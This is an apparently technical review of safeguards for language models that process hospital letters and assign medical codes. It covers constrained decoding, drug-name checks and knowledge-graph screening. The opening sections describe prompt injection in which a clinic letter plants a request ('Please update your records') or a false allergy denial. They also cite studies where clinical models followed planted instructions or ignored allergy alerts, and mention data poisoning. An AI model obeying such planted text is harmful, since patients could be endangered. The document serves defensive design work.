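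*Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* reports documented evidence that clinical models can follow instructions planted in their input. Screening prompts and outputs does not by itself stop a determined attacker. In *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) describe products that do this screening while a system runs, including Nvidia NeMo and Guardrails AI, but they give no detection rates.

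### Marking the letter as data

The hospital's software can put markers around the letter when it builds the prompt. Its fixed instructions then direct the model to treat everything between the markers as material to read, and not to carry out any request found there. The model is then more likely to treat "Please update your records" as part of the letter than as a task.

Marking adds a few tokens per letter and creates no work for reviewers. But the model still processes the instructions and the letter as one sequence, so the markers change the probabilities of the next tokens without making any output impossible.

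The closest clinical evidence comes from the two reminder experiments, which also relied on extra sentences in the prompt and found that they helped but left many errors. Neither experiment tested markers, so a hospital would have to measure their effect on its own letters. Markers also don't protect against false facts, because a false "no known drug allergies" is just as misleading when the model correctly treats it as data.

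### Giving the reading model no power to act

A stronger measure is to give the model that reads letters no tools, so it cannot write to the record, send messages or open other charts. It returns a proposal, and ordinary software controls what happens to it. If a planted sentence changes the model's output, the direct result is a bad proposal, which later checks or a reviewer can still stop.

In the invented hospital, the software accepts only new diagnoses and medication entries from the letter service. It has no command for removing an allergy, so the clinic's letter cannot delete one, whatever the model outputs. When an allergy specialist writes that tests have ruled out a penicillin allergy, a member of staff has to remove it from the record manually.

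This protection is weaker if the hospital releases some proposals without review, because the model can then indirectly add entries to the record, limited only by the checks on its output.

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a Duke University study, tested limits of this kind as part of a set of five rule-based gates. One gate enforces limits on the model's authority, and another verifies its tool calls. The study used 2,935 scenarios based on patient encounters at three hospital sites. Without the gates, 24.9% of outputs from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, broke a safety rule. With the gates on and doubtful outputs sent to a clinician, no output that reached users broke one, even when the researchers added pressure from authority to the scenarios. With the gates on but no clinician to take the doubtful outputs, the rate was 2.4%.

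The result of zero violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rules that the gates enforce also define what counts as a violation, and an output that the gates withhold cannot count as one. An emergency physician reviewed 30 of the outputs that the gates had let through and rated 5 as potentially harmful, all because of errors in clinical reasoning. The results also cover the gates in combination, so they don't show how much the limits on authority and tools contributed.

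### Extracting facts into fixed fields

The hospital can also split the work into two steps. First, a model reads the letter and fills in a form with fields for each drug, dose, frequency, diagnosis and allergy. Software checks that each field has the right type of content, such as a number with a unit for a dose. Then a second model call proposes the codes using only the completed form.

A request such as "Please update your records" has no field on the form, so it should not reach the second step. This works only if the fields are narrow, because a free-text field called "other comments" would let the request through. Planted text can also influence the first step and put a wrong value in a valid field, such as a false statement about allergies in the allergy field.

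The main drawback of using a form is lost detail. A doctor may write that the patient's mother remembered a rash after penicillin, probably from a virus. On a form with only "allergic" and "not allergic", either answer would be misleading. Each letter also needs two model calls instead of one, and someone has to revise the form when clinics begin to report something new.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system with a related design. Its software supplies every number the model may use in a summary, and a filter rejects any summary with a number it cannot trace to a field in the prompt. According to the paper, this limits fabrication but not misinterpretation.

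Fixed fields also leave out irrelevant text that might influence the model. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports on a Mount Sinai test of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic across 33 clinical scenarios. The models chose a drug in 35% of responses when it was not advertised, and in 47.6% when a clearly labelled advertisement for it came before the case. Advertisements for clinically inferior products generally had little effect, so the changed choices were often medically reasonable, and a check for appropriateness would have accepted them.

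The researchers did not test extraction. But if a clinic's letters carried a drug company's banner, extracting them into a form with no field for the banner would give the second step nearly the same input as in the condition without advertising.

### Comparing the letter with the record

A false statement about allergies can pass through all of these defences. To catch it, the hospital has to compare the letter with something else it knows about the patient. After extraction, the software looks up each fact in her record:

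| Item | Clinic's letter | Patient record |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | None known | Penicillin, severe reaction, 2014 |
| Amoxicillin | 500 mg three times a day, newly started | Not listed |

The first of two hard checks finds that the letter denies an allergy listed in the record, so the software keeps the allergy and notes the disagreement. The second compares the new drug with the recorded allergy. It needs a drug database that classes amoxicillin as a penicillin, because the two names do not match as text. Amoxicillin fails this check, so the software withholds the medication entry. It also refers the letter to a clinician immediately, ahead of the ordinary queue, because the patient may already be taking the drug.

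The clinician sees both statements with their dates and sources, and contacts the patient and the clinic. The record could be wrong. Many people with a recorded penicillin allergy are found to tolerate penicillin when a specialist tests them, and this patient may have been tested since 2014. The software should not overwrite either statement, because the comparison can detect a contradiction but cannot determine which statement is correct.

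It would be risky to let the language model decide between a charted recommendation and a request that contradicts it. In the discharge cases that Omar and colleagues used, the prompt contained both, and the models still made a harmful choice in 46.6% of runs without a reminder. The unsafe options in the written scenarios included ignoring an allergy alert.

The time needed to review conflicts depends on how often letters and records disagree. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 daily letters mention allergies and 10% of those conflict with the record. At three minutes each, the 80 conflicts would take a reviewer four hours a day. The hospital could send letters for urgent review only when a new drug conflicts with a recorded allergy, perhaps 5 a day. For the other 75, the software would leave the allergy record unchanged and put the disagreement in a slower queue.

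There is little direct evidence for this use. Ghafouri's rule-based checker, which had access to the full patient record, helped detect planted errors in the actions of AI agents, but that test did not involve incoming letters.

The comparison also works only for facts that the record already covers. A false new diagnosis may not contradict anything in it, and a new patient may have no record to compare against. An error already in the record is worse, because the next letter that repeats it will match the record and look reliable. The hospital should store the source of each entry, so that a clinic's second letter does not count as independent confirmation of its first.

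## Restricting generation to valid medical codes

Once the first model call has filled in the form, a second call turns each diagnosis into a code. The cardiologist's letter doesn't specify the type of atrial fibrillation, so the correct ICD-10 code is I48.9. An unconstrained model can produce I48.7, which does not exist. Software can prevent nonexistent codes completely by restricting the model to a list of valid ones, but it is much harder to stop the model from choosing a valid code that doesn't fit the patient.

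### How well language models know the codes

Early chatbots handled medical code systems poorly. Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues (2023) found in *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* that GPT-4 described C63.2, the code for cancer of the scrotum, as cancer of the left testis. In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) gave eight models a mix of real and fake codes and told them to name only the real ones. Some of the fakes were made by changing a code's final digit. GPT-4 ignored the fakes 36% of the time, and the other seven models never did. Most of the scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the number of trials was probably very small.

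Those models are long out of date. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested two small open models on real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of proposed codes that are right) and recall R (the share of right codes that the model proposes):

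F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for the larger model (Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters) on MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 codes. The last column averages the F1 scores of individual codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one.

| Method | 50 commonest codes | All codes | All codes, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no training | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
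| Fine-tuning on coded summaries | 73.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| The same, with hints about missed codes | 73.4 | 58.7 | 21.2 |
| PLM-ICD (older, specialised) | 73.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated several code lists for each summary, and training made the lists with higher F1 more likely. The model received hints only during training, and these were codes it had missed earlier. PLM-ICD computes a score for every code it can assign instead of generating text, so it can't leave rare codes out of consideration.

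Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, but rare codes remain a serious weakness. Even "all codes" excludes codes with fewer than ten training examples. With hints, 63% of the model's proposed codes matched the hospital's, and it found 55% of the codes the hospital had assigned. Wang and colleagues discarded invalid codes before scoring, so the 37% that didn't match were still real codes. Some of the missed codes may not have been in the summary. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* that MIMIC's codes cover a patient's whole hospital stay, which makes them hard to verify from a single note.

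Larger models can do much better without training. In Yuan and colleagues' own test, on short outpatient notes, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached an F1 of 55.6 with a detailed prompt. That test is not comparable to the one in the table, but the table's 3.0 isn't typical of all prompted models.

### Constrained decoding step by step

Constrained decoding changes how software picks the next token, not how the model computes probabilities. The software first stores the valid codes in a prefix tree, which keeps each shared beginning only once. The codes I48.0, I48.1 and I48.9, for example, share one path through "I48." and then split into a branch for each final digit. Generation then goes as follows:

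1. The software starts at the root of the tree, with nothing written.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid code continues that way. This step is known as masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, moves down the tree and returns to step 2, until it reaches the end of a code.

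Let m(t) be 1 if at least one valid code begins with the text so far followed by token t, and 0 otherwise. If p is the model's own probability, the masked probability q of token t at step i is

q(t | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = m(t) · p(t | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / Σᵥ m(v) · p(v | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "I48." the model gives 0.50 to "9", 0.20 to "7", 0.15 to "1", 0.10 to "0" and 0.05 to "2". Masking removes the "7", which leaves a total of 0.80. The probability of "9" rises to 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, and the other three rise in the same proportion.

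In practice the tree is harder to follow because a token can contain several characters, such as "48" or "8.9". *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch as a key problem for decoders that apply formal rules, since a token can span several of the rules' units or only part of one. The software therefore has to check each token's full text against the tree. It must also allow the output to end only where a complete code ends, or the model could stop at "I4".

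*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every finished output of a masked decoder is valid under its rules. Reminders and markers in a hospital's prompt can't guarantee this. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that such guarantees cover what the decoder can emit, not which outputs the model assigns high probability or whether the result is correct. It names XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines as software that does this masking. A hospital that rents a model over the internet depends on its provider to offer something similar.

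### Why masking can favour the wrong code

The mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid code, but not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose the first token commits the output to branch A or branch B of the tree, and each branch contains one valid code. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Without the mask, its probability of completing a valid code is 0.1 after choosing A and 0.9 after choosing B.

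| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Valid share of continuations | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Valid code, when the model writes freely | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Valid code, with masking | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Valid code, conditioned on validity | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The mask allows both first tokens, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. After A, it removes 90% of the probability and leaves only one valid ending. The decoder therefore outputs the code starting with A 60% of the time, or every time if it always picks the most likely token.

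Conditioning on validity means keeping only the valid outputs from a model that writes freely. These have a total probability of 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42, so B's share is 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a starker example with 17 valid strings to which a model assigns equal probability. Masking gives one of them a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17, because it is the only valid string that starts with a 0.

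Masking also makes A's code look far more certain than it is. Software that computes confidence from the masked probabilities gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, although the model had only a 6% chance of writing that code without masking, or 14% if only valid codes are counted. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule. At each step, the allowed tokens have a total probability before masking. Masking divides the output's original probability by the product of these totals across all steps. The product is 0.1 for A's code and 0.9 for B's, so masking multiplies A's probability by 10 and B's by only 1.11. Any system that uses confidence to decide which cases a clinician sees should therefore compute it from the original probabilities.

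The same rule explains how masking can both help and distort at once. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that masking raises the probability of the right answer whenever it removes an invalid token that the model might have chosen while generating that answer, and otherwise leaves the probability unchanged. If B's code is right, masking raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, but it also raises the wrong code's probability from 0.06 to 0.60.

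### Correcting the distortion

The ideal correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from that token without constraints. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 for B, which are in the right ratio. Computing that chance exactly is usually impractical because it requires summing over all possible continuations.

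The simplest way around this is to let the model write freely and try again until the output is valid. This reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly, and in the example it would take 2.4 attempts on average. Özgü and colleagues reject it as too slow for complicated formats and not guaranteed to succeed within a fixed number of attempts. For medical codes it may add little computation, because a model that writes a valid code 98% of the time rarely needs a second attempt.

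Other methods learn from failed attempts or estimate the correction in advance:

- ASAp samples repeatedly and adjusts the probabilities after each attempt. Özgü and colleagues found it up to 20 times slower than plain masking. Two related methods, CARS and MCMC, were also slow in a pilot, and CARS rejected 44–62% of its attempts.
- Ctrl-G pairs the language model with a simpler model for which the sums are computable. Someone has to train that second model, and the method restricts the kinds of rules it can handle.
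- SHIM, from Özgü and colleagues, uses 1,000 unrestricted outputs to train a small model that predicts whether a partial output will end up valid. Decoding takes at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. On average, its best versions cut the gap from the conditioned distribution (measured as KL divergence) by a factor of four to five.
- *AdapTrack* (2025) has the same aim, which it defines as keeping the model's own probability ratio between any two valid outputs.

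Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM on logic formulas and database queries, not on medical codes. A hospital could also avoid the problem by narrowing the choice to about 20 candidate codes. The software can then compute the model's full probability for each candidate and divide it by the sum for all the candidates, which gives the model's exact probabilities conditional on that shortlist.

None of these corrections guarantees a correct code, and they can make the output worse. Suppose the patient has atrial fibrillation. Branch A is I48, the category for atrial fibrillation, where the model often writes endings that don't exist. Branch B is R00, where it reliably writes R00.2, the code for palpitations. Conditioning on validity gives palpitations a probability of 86%, the same as letting the model write freely and discarding the invalid codes. Masking would produce a code for atrial fibrillation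 more often. The hospital should compare both methods on letters that its own coders have coded.

### Letting the model write titles

Building the prefix tree from the codes' titles can reduce spelling failures of this kind, since the training text of language models contains far more disease names than codes. The software then looks up the code for the finished title. In *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking*, Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) did this with BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter model further trained on biomedical text. They told the model which words in a document mentioned a disease or procedure, and it had to produce the matching ICD-10 title.

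Although the masked decoder could output only valid titles, the prompted model chose the correct one for 6.36% of mentions in CodiEsp, a collection of coded Spanish case reports. It chose a title from the correct chapter, such as "diseases of the circulatory system", for only 31%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 63.39%, and a version that processed all the mentions in a document together reached 66.85%. On MDACE, a set of annotated MIMIC records, the best fine-tuned model reached 64.88%, compared with 10.36% for prompting.

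Every answer in these tests was a valid code, so a validity check could not have distinguished the prompted model from the best fine-tuned one, although their accuracy on CodiEsp differed by about 60 percentage points. Barreiros and colleagues always picked the most likely allowed token, so the distortion may have caused some of the prompted model's failures, but they didn't test a corrected decoder. The fine-tuned scores also somewhat overstate how well the models would perform in a hospital, which would first have to find the mentions.

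Yuan and colleagues also found that including code descriptions in the output helps. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3 on 67 notes. Its F1 fell from 32.7 to 0 when it was trained to write only codes, but rose from 40.6 to 56.9 when it was trained to write each code followed by its description.

### Searching first and letting the model choose

The software can search the terminology for likely codes and ask the model to pick one, instead of opening the whole tree to it. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories. The test used 437 expressions that people had typed into a code search engine in Brazilian Portuguese, such as "dor coluna" (back pain). The engine compared each expression's embedding with those of 73,563 known terms and returned the 10 to 200 closest.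 Each of 33 models then had to choose a code from these results.

Taking the first search result gave an F1 of 80.4. The best model, GPT-4.5, reached 87.4 when given 100 search results, and 28 of the 33 models scored above 80. Five small models did worse than the first search result even at their best. Invalid codes almost disappeared for most models, without masking.

This is a good result for such a simple method, but it is mostly due to the search engine. The language model also adds errors that the hospital can't detect by checking whether codes are valid. About 19% of the codes that GPT-4.5 selected in its best run were wrong. Better search would help only a little. When de Almeida and colleagues counted only the expressions whose search results contained a correct code, the best F1 was 89.2.

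The task was easier than reading hospital letters because each expression was short, ICPC-2 has less than a tenth as many categories as ICD-10, and there was no need to work out whether a disease was the patient's or a relative's. The study also did not test whether models are biased towards codes near the top of the list.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

Yuan and colleagues reversed the order. They had a model propose codes, gathered related codes from the ICD-10 hierarchy and index, and then asked a model to choose the best match for the note. This should catch codes that are close but wrong. In one case, the first model coded pain in the right knee (M25.561) when the note described the left knee, and the second step changed the code to M25.562.

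They tested the method on 120 outpatient notes and used another 87 for training and development. Two experts had coded each note. The last column of the table shows what F1 would be if the second step always picked the right code when it was available.

| Model | Codes as proposed | After verification | Perfect verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
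| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

Yuan and colleagues report an improvement of up to 16 points for Haiku 3, but 15.3 of these come from fine-tuning and only 0.7 from verification. Verification helped the weaker coders but did almost nothing for the stronger ones. A stronger coder proposes more right codes, so verification has more chances to replace a right code with a wrong one. Even perfect verification would leave many errors, because the right code is often unrelated to the proposed one.

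Looking up each code after the model writes it is much simpler. If the model writes I48.7, the software finds no such code and refers the case to a reviewer. This takes reviewers some time, but the invalid code is a useful warning, since a model that invents a code may also have misunderstood the diagnosis. Masking would hide that warning by making the model produce a valid code instead.

Suppose the invented hospital's model proposes 5,000 codes a day, of which 100 do not exist and 750 exist but are wrong. A lookup sends the 100 to reviewers but misses the 750. Masking replaces the 100 with valid codes. If half of the replacements are right, 50 more codes are correct, but 800 wrong codes pass the validity check and reviewers see none of them. The software can still flag doubtful codes if it stores the share of probability that the mask removed at each step. A code should go to a reviewer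 if masking removed 90% at any step, as it did in branch A.

### Fine-tuning and output schemas

Fine-tuning had the largest effect in all three studies that measured it, but it does not guarantee valid codes. Wang and colleagues still needed software to discard malformed and invalid ones. Fine-tuning also adds no information newer than the training data, and a hospital needs many correctly coded documents to cover rare diseases. In Barreiros and colleagues' CodiEsp test, the best model's accuracy was 47% for codes that appeared at most once in its training data.

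An output schema is a template for the answer, such as a JSON object with one field for the code and another for the supporting sentence. Software can enforce it with the same masking method. A schema that only requires a letter, two digits, a point and another digit would accept the invented code I48.7, so the schema has to list the permitted codes to exclude invented ones.

Schemas are most useful for small models, because enforcing a format changes nothing if the model already follows it. In the ICPC-2 study, a model with 1 billion parameters used the requested format in 1.5% of its answers, while every model with more than 4 billion parameters did so in at least 93.9%.

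These methods work well together. The invented hospital could search for 20 candidate codes, have a fine-tuned model choose among them, and use a schema to keep the answer in the right form. A final lookup takes almost no computation and would catch a mistake in the other software.

### Why a valid code can still be wrong

In most of the errors that Yuan and colleagues describe, the models used real codes but broke coding rules. They coded a symptom, such as difficulty walking, when the note gave a slipped disc as its cause. They also coded suspected conditions as if a doctor had confirmed them. In one case, a model mistook a haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and gave the patient a diabetes code.

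Checking combinations of codes can catch some errors that checking single codes would miss. Boyle and colleagues found that GPT-4 assigned one patient both B27.89 and B27.80, the codes for mononucleosis with and without complications. Software can flag any pair of mutually exclusive codes for review. It can also check a code against the patient's sex, age or affected side of the body. But none of these rules would catch the brother's diabetes being coded as the patient's, so the software also needs the sentence on which the model based each code. Comparing the code with that sentence is part of the checks on text.

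### When no code on the list fits

A masked decoder must output a code from its tree, so if the right code is missing, it outputs a wrong one that passes every validity check. The code for COVID-19, U07.1, dates from February 2020. A service with a 2019 list could not have produced it, and would probably have chosen a general code for coronavirus infection or viral pneumonia. If an unconstrained model had written U07.1, the code would have failed the lookup, and staff would have learned from the failures that their list was out of date.

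The list therefore needs an entry for "no suitable code", which sends the diagnosis to a reviewer. Adding it to the tree is easy, but models seldom use it. De Almeida and colleagues told the models to return an empty answer if no result was good enough, but most still struggled to do so. For example, a small model coded the expression "inguinal" as groin pain, although the word alone is too vague to code. The models that Klang and colleagues tested on mismatched patient records also tended not to write "UNKNOWN".

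Masking slightly strengthens the model's tendency to avoid answering "no suitable code". The model can always complete that answer once it has started, but much of the probability it gives to other branches may lead to codes that don't exist. Masking doesn't account for this difference, so "no suitable code" gets less probability than it should. The hospital should also send a diagnosis to a reviewer when the search finds no term close to the letter's wording, whatever the model answers. It can test both routes by removing the right code from the list for a sample of letters and counting how often the service flags the diagnosis.

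### Keeping the list current

Every code needs a version number beside it because a code can be valid in one edition and not in another. In the international version of ICD-10, I48.9 covers unspecified atrial fibrillation and flutter, but the US version, ICD-10-CM, divides it into I48.91 for fibrillation and I48.92 for flutter. Only the most detailed codes in ICD-10-CM are valid for billing, as Yuan and colleagues note, so a tree for a US hospital must not let the output end at I48.9.

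Coding systems also change over time. Through September 2019, US hospitals could bill persistent atrial fibrillation as I48.1, but from October they had to choose between I48.11 and I48.19. The date of care determines which edition applies, so a service that processes old letters needs more than one tree and must select the right one for each letter. Drug terminologies change faster. RxNorm has a new release every month, and MedDRA has two a year.

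An update to the code list must reach every part of the service that uses it: the tree, the search index, the lookup and any schema with permitted values. If the hospital updates the search index but not the tree, the search can offer a new code that the decoder cannot write. The software should compare the version numbers of these parts at startup and fail closed if they differ.

Adding a code to the tree allows the model to generate it but doesn't make the model likely to do so. A model trained before 2020 would give U07.1 a very low probability even after the update. Showing the model the new code's title alongside the other search results avoids retraining, which is a strong practical reason to search first. After each release, the hospital should test the service on letters that require the new codes, and have staff code those diagnoses by hand until it passes.

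## Checking generated text against drug lists and knowledge bases

For the cardiologist's patient, the invented hospital's model might write the medication entry "Apixaban 5 mg, take one tablet by mouth twice a day for atrial fibrillation." Constrained decoding can restrict the entry's drug code to a list, but the rest of the entry has too many acceptable wordings to list in advance, so software has to check the entry after the model has written it.

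### Turning names into comparable terms

The software first finds the names of drugs, diseases and adverse events in both the letter and the output. It can look up each phrase in a dictionary or run a small model trained to label such names. It then maps each name to an entry in a medical terminology. If the cardiologist wrote "Eliquis", a brand name for apixaban, the software can treat the two names as one drug because RxNorm links them.

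Once both texts are lists of terms, comparing them is simple. Let S be the set of drugs in the letter and O the set in the output. The difference O \ S contains drugs found only in the output, which the model may have invented, and S \ O contains those found only in the letter, which the model may have left out. A two-way check flags a case if either difference is not empty.

A two-way check suits translation, where every drug in the source should also be in the result. It works less well for the hospital, whose letters mention many drugs that don't belong in a new entry, such as aspirin that the patient stopped last year or her brother's metformin. If 600 of the 2,000 daily letters mention such a drug, the check would flag all 600 even if every output were correct. The hospital should stop any output that contains a drug missing from the source (O \ S), and treat source drugs missing from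 the output (S \ O) as a soft check.

| Letter | Output | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Eliquis | Apixaban | Pass, because both names map to one drug |
| Apixaban | "Apixiban" | Repair the spelling, then check again |
| Apixaban | Amiodarone | Stop and refer to a clinician |
| Apixaban, and aspirin stopped last year | Apixaban | Pass, with a note to the reviewer |

Comparing the output with the letter can't reveal a mistake in the letter itself, so the software also needs to check the output against a trusted source, such as a drug catalogue or the patient's record. It still needs the comparison with the letter, because the amiodarone in the table would pass a check against a drug database.

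### The drug-name check in translated safety reports

Hakim and colleagues built a two-way check for the English translations of GSK's Japanese side-effect reports. It uses text search patterns to find names from GSK's own drug dictionary, which links generic names to trade names, and from MedDRA, which has about 28,000 preferred terms for adverse events. Flagged cases leave the normal process, and software or a person must correct them.

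Hakim and colleagues tested the check on 20 cases, drawn at random from 210 translations that drug-safety experts had reviewed. It flagged every drug name that the experts had marked as invented. This is promising but weak evidence because the sample is small. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, a check that misses 14% of such names would have had a 5% chance of catching every one. If only five cases had contained one, a check that misses 45% would have had the same chance.

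The translations themselves were poor. The experts judged 35% of the 210 clinically accurate, and found these errors:

| Type of error | Share of translations |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 71% |
| Wrong date or time | 64% |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 60% |
| Contradictions | 41% |
| Wrong dosage | 16% |

The translation model, mT5-XL, dates from 2020 and is small by current standards. Hakim and colleagues chose it from three models that could run on their own servers. A current model would probably make far fewer of these errors, so the percentages are useful mainly for showing how much a drug-name check misses. The check doesn't examine dates or dosages.

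The check also missed some misspelled drug names, because it compares the sets of names found in the two texts. If a report mentions apixaban and the translation contains only "apixoban", which is in no dictionary, the software finds no drug in the translation and flags apixaban as missing. But if the translation also spells the name correctly at least once, both texts yield the same set, {apixaban}, and the case passes no matter how many other mentions are misspelled.

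Allowing for small spelling differences would catch "apixoban", but a tolerance of two characters would also match quinine, a malaria drug, with quinidine, a heart rhythm drug. The software should therefore show approximate matches to a reviewer unless the letter makes clear which drug is meant. Hakim and colleagues suggest fixing misspellings when a report arrives, or using the drug name from the report's structured fields.

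Adverse events were harder to match than drugs. Hakim and colleagues ran the same comparison on the existing human translations and expected almost no unmatched terms, but many cases had a high proportion of unmatched events. Some of these may have been real translation errors, since bilingual experts judged only 60% of the human translations correct. Hakim and colleagues also point out that adverse event names contain more ordinary words than drug names do. "Felt dizzy on standing", for example, describes a recognised event without using its official name. If a hospital blocked every text that failed this comparison, it would block many accurate ones.

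Hakim and colleagues argue for running the check before human review because a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name has still read it, and may later remember it as part of the case. Removing the worst errors first avoids this.

### Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

A set of drug names also doesn't show which dose belongs to which drug. If a letter lists apixaban 5 mg and bisoprolol 2.5 mg, an output that swaps the two doses still contains the right drugs and the right numbers. To catch the swap, software has to compare each instruction part by part.

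Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system they built for Amazon Pharmacy that checks generated text against drug information. At the pharmacy, technicians retype each prescriber's directions in a standard form and pharmacists then verify them. If a pharmacist finds an error and sends the directions back, the pharmacy records a near miss. Some errors are dangerous. For patients who take methotrexate once a week, for example, typing "daily" instead of "weekly" can cause a fatal overdose.

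MEDIC suggests directions to the technician in three stages:

1. Hundreds of pattern-based rules expand abbreviations and tidy the prescriber's text.
2. DistilBERT, a small language model, labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. It marks words that are already there and doesn't write new ones.
3. Software fills in missing parts from a medication catalogue where it can, puts the parts in order and applies five stop rules.

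The catalogue combines RxNorm, data from the US Food and Drug Administration and Amazon Pharmacy's own records, and lists the expected verb, route or dosage form for many drugs. MEDIC makes no suggestion if any labelled part conflicts with the catalogue, for instance if the labelled verb is "apply" but the drug is a tablet, for which the expected verb is "take". It also stops if a part has more than one value, if the frequency is missing, if a tablet or capsule has no dose, or, for some drugs, if there is a dose without a verb.

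Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two other approaches on 1,200 past prescriptions. They used T5, an older text-generating model that they had fine-tuned on 1.5 million directions, and Claude 2.1, a general model from 2023 given up to ten examples in its prompt. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted them. T5 made 1.51 times as many such errors as MEDIC, and the best version of Claude made 4.38 times as many. One of Claude's errors added a bedtime dose of insulin.

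MEDIC's lead over T5 came from its stop rules, which blocked suggestions for about 20% of prescriptions. For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made 58 on the prescriptions where MEDIC gave a suggestion and about 93 on those where it gave none. More than 60% of T5's errors were therefore in cases the rules would have stopped. T5's confidence scores were misleadingly high in these cases, so they couldn't replace the rules. Using the stop rules to decide when T5 may answer might have worked better than either system.

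The comparison favours MEDIC in one way, because it counts every case where MEDIC stops as error-free, even though the technician must then type the directions without help and may make a mistake.

MEDIC also compares each part of what the technician types with what the prescriber wrote and warns of any difference. In a test on 795 past near misses, it flagged 95.1% of the errors. It was weaker on verbs and dosage forms, mainly because the catalogue lacked some of this information. Every case in the test contained an error, so the test could not measure the false alarm rate. Pais and colleagues report that the warnings performed differently in live use, partly because of unpredictable human behaviour and poor data.

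For the live test, Amazon Pharmacy replaced its existing suggestion software with MEDIC and compared results before and after. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26–40%). Technicians accepted more of the suggestions and edited fewer of those they accepted.

This is stronger evidence than most checks have, because it comes from a working pharmacy. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, and Amazon kept the underlying error rates confidential. The measure also counts only errors that pharmacists caught. If pharmacists had come to trust the new suggestions and checked them less carefully, recorded near misses would have fallen even if the number of errors had not.

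The invented hospital would have to handle harder inputs than MEDIC did. Pais and colleagues tested MEDIC on electronic prescriptions with a single instruction, which made up over 98% of the pharmacy's directions, and excluded faxes and scans. A hospital letter may list ten drugs and a schedule for reducing the dose of one of them. There is also little research to compare MEDIC with. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, includes only five studies of medication safety tasks such as extracting drug details and detecting dispensing errors.

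### Screening claims against a knowledge graph

A drug catalogue describes one product at a time. A knowledge graph also records how medical concepts relate to one another, for example that apixaban prevents stroke or that amoxicillin is a penicillin. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026) combines sources on drugs, diseases and genes into a graph of 847,392 concepts with about 3.2 million links.

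Software screens a text by breaking it into claims with the same form as the graph's links (concept, relation, concept) and looking up each claim in the graph. "Amoxicillin treats atrial fibrillation" would fail because the graph has no such link, even though dictionaries list both terms.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues proposed screening model outputs against a knowledge graph to catch harmful statements from models whose training data contained planted misinformation. The screen compares outputs with relationships fixed in the graph, so it does not rely on the model to verify its own statements.

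According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about 80% of its flags were correct. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless statements that were flagged, also depends on how common harmful statements were in the test. It would be about 23% if half the statements were harmful and about 2.6% if a tenth were.

The difference matters a great deal to a hospital where harmful statements are rare. If its model writes 10,000 statements, of which 100 are harmful, the screen would catch 92 of the harmful ones at either rate. At the higher rate, it would also flag about 2,275 acceptable statements, and only 4% of all flags would be correct. At the lower rate, it would flag about 250 acceptable statements, and 27% of all flags would be correct.

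Many false alarms would come from gaps in the graph, since a missing link doesn't show that a claim is false. A doctor may prescribe a drug for a use that regulators approved last month, or for an unapproved use that specialists accept. The hospital could reduce this problem by treating a missing link as a soft check and stopping only claims that contradict a link in the graph, such as a recorded contraindication.

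### Repair, or stop

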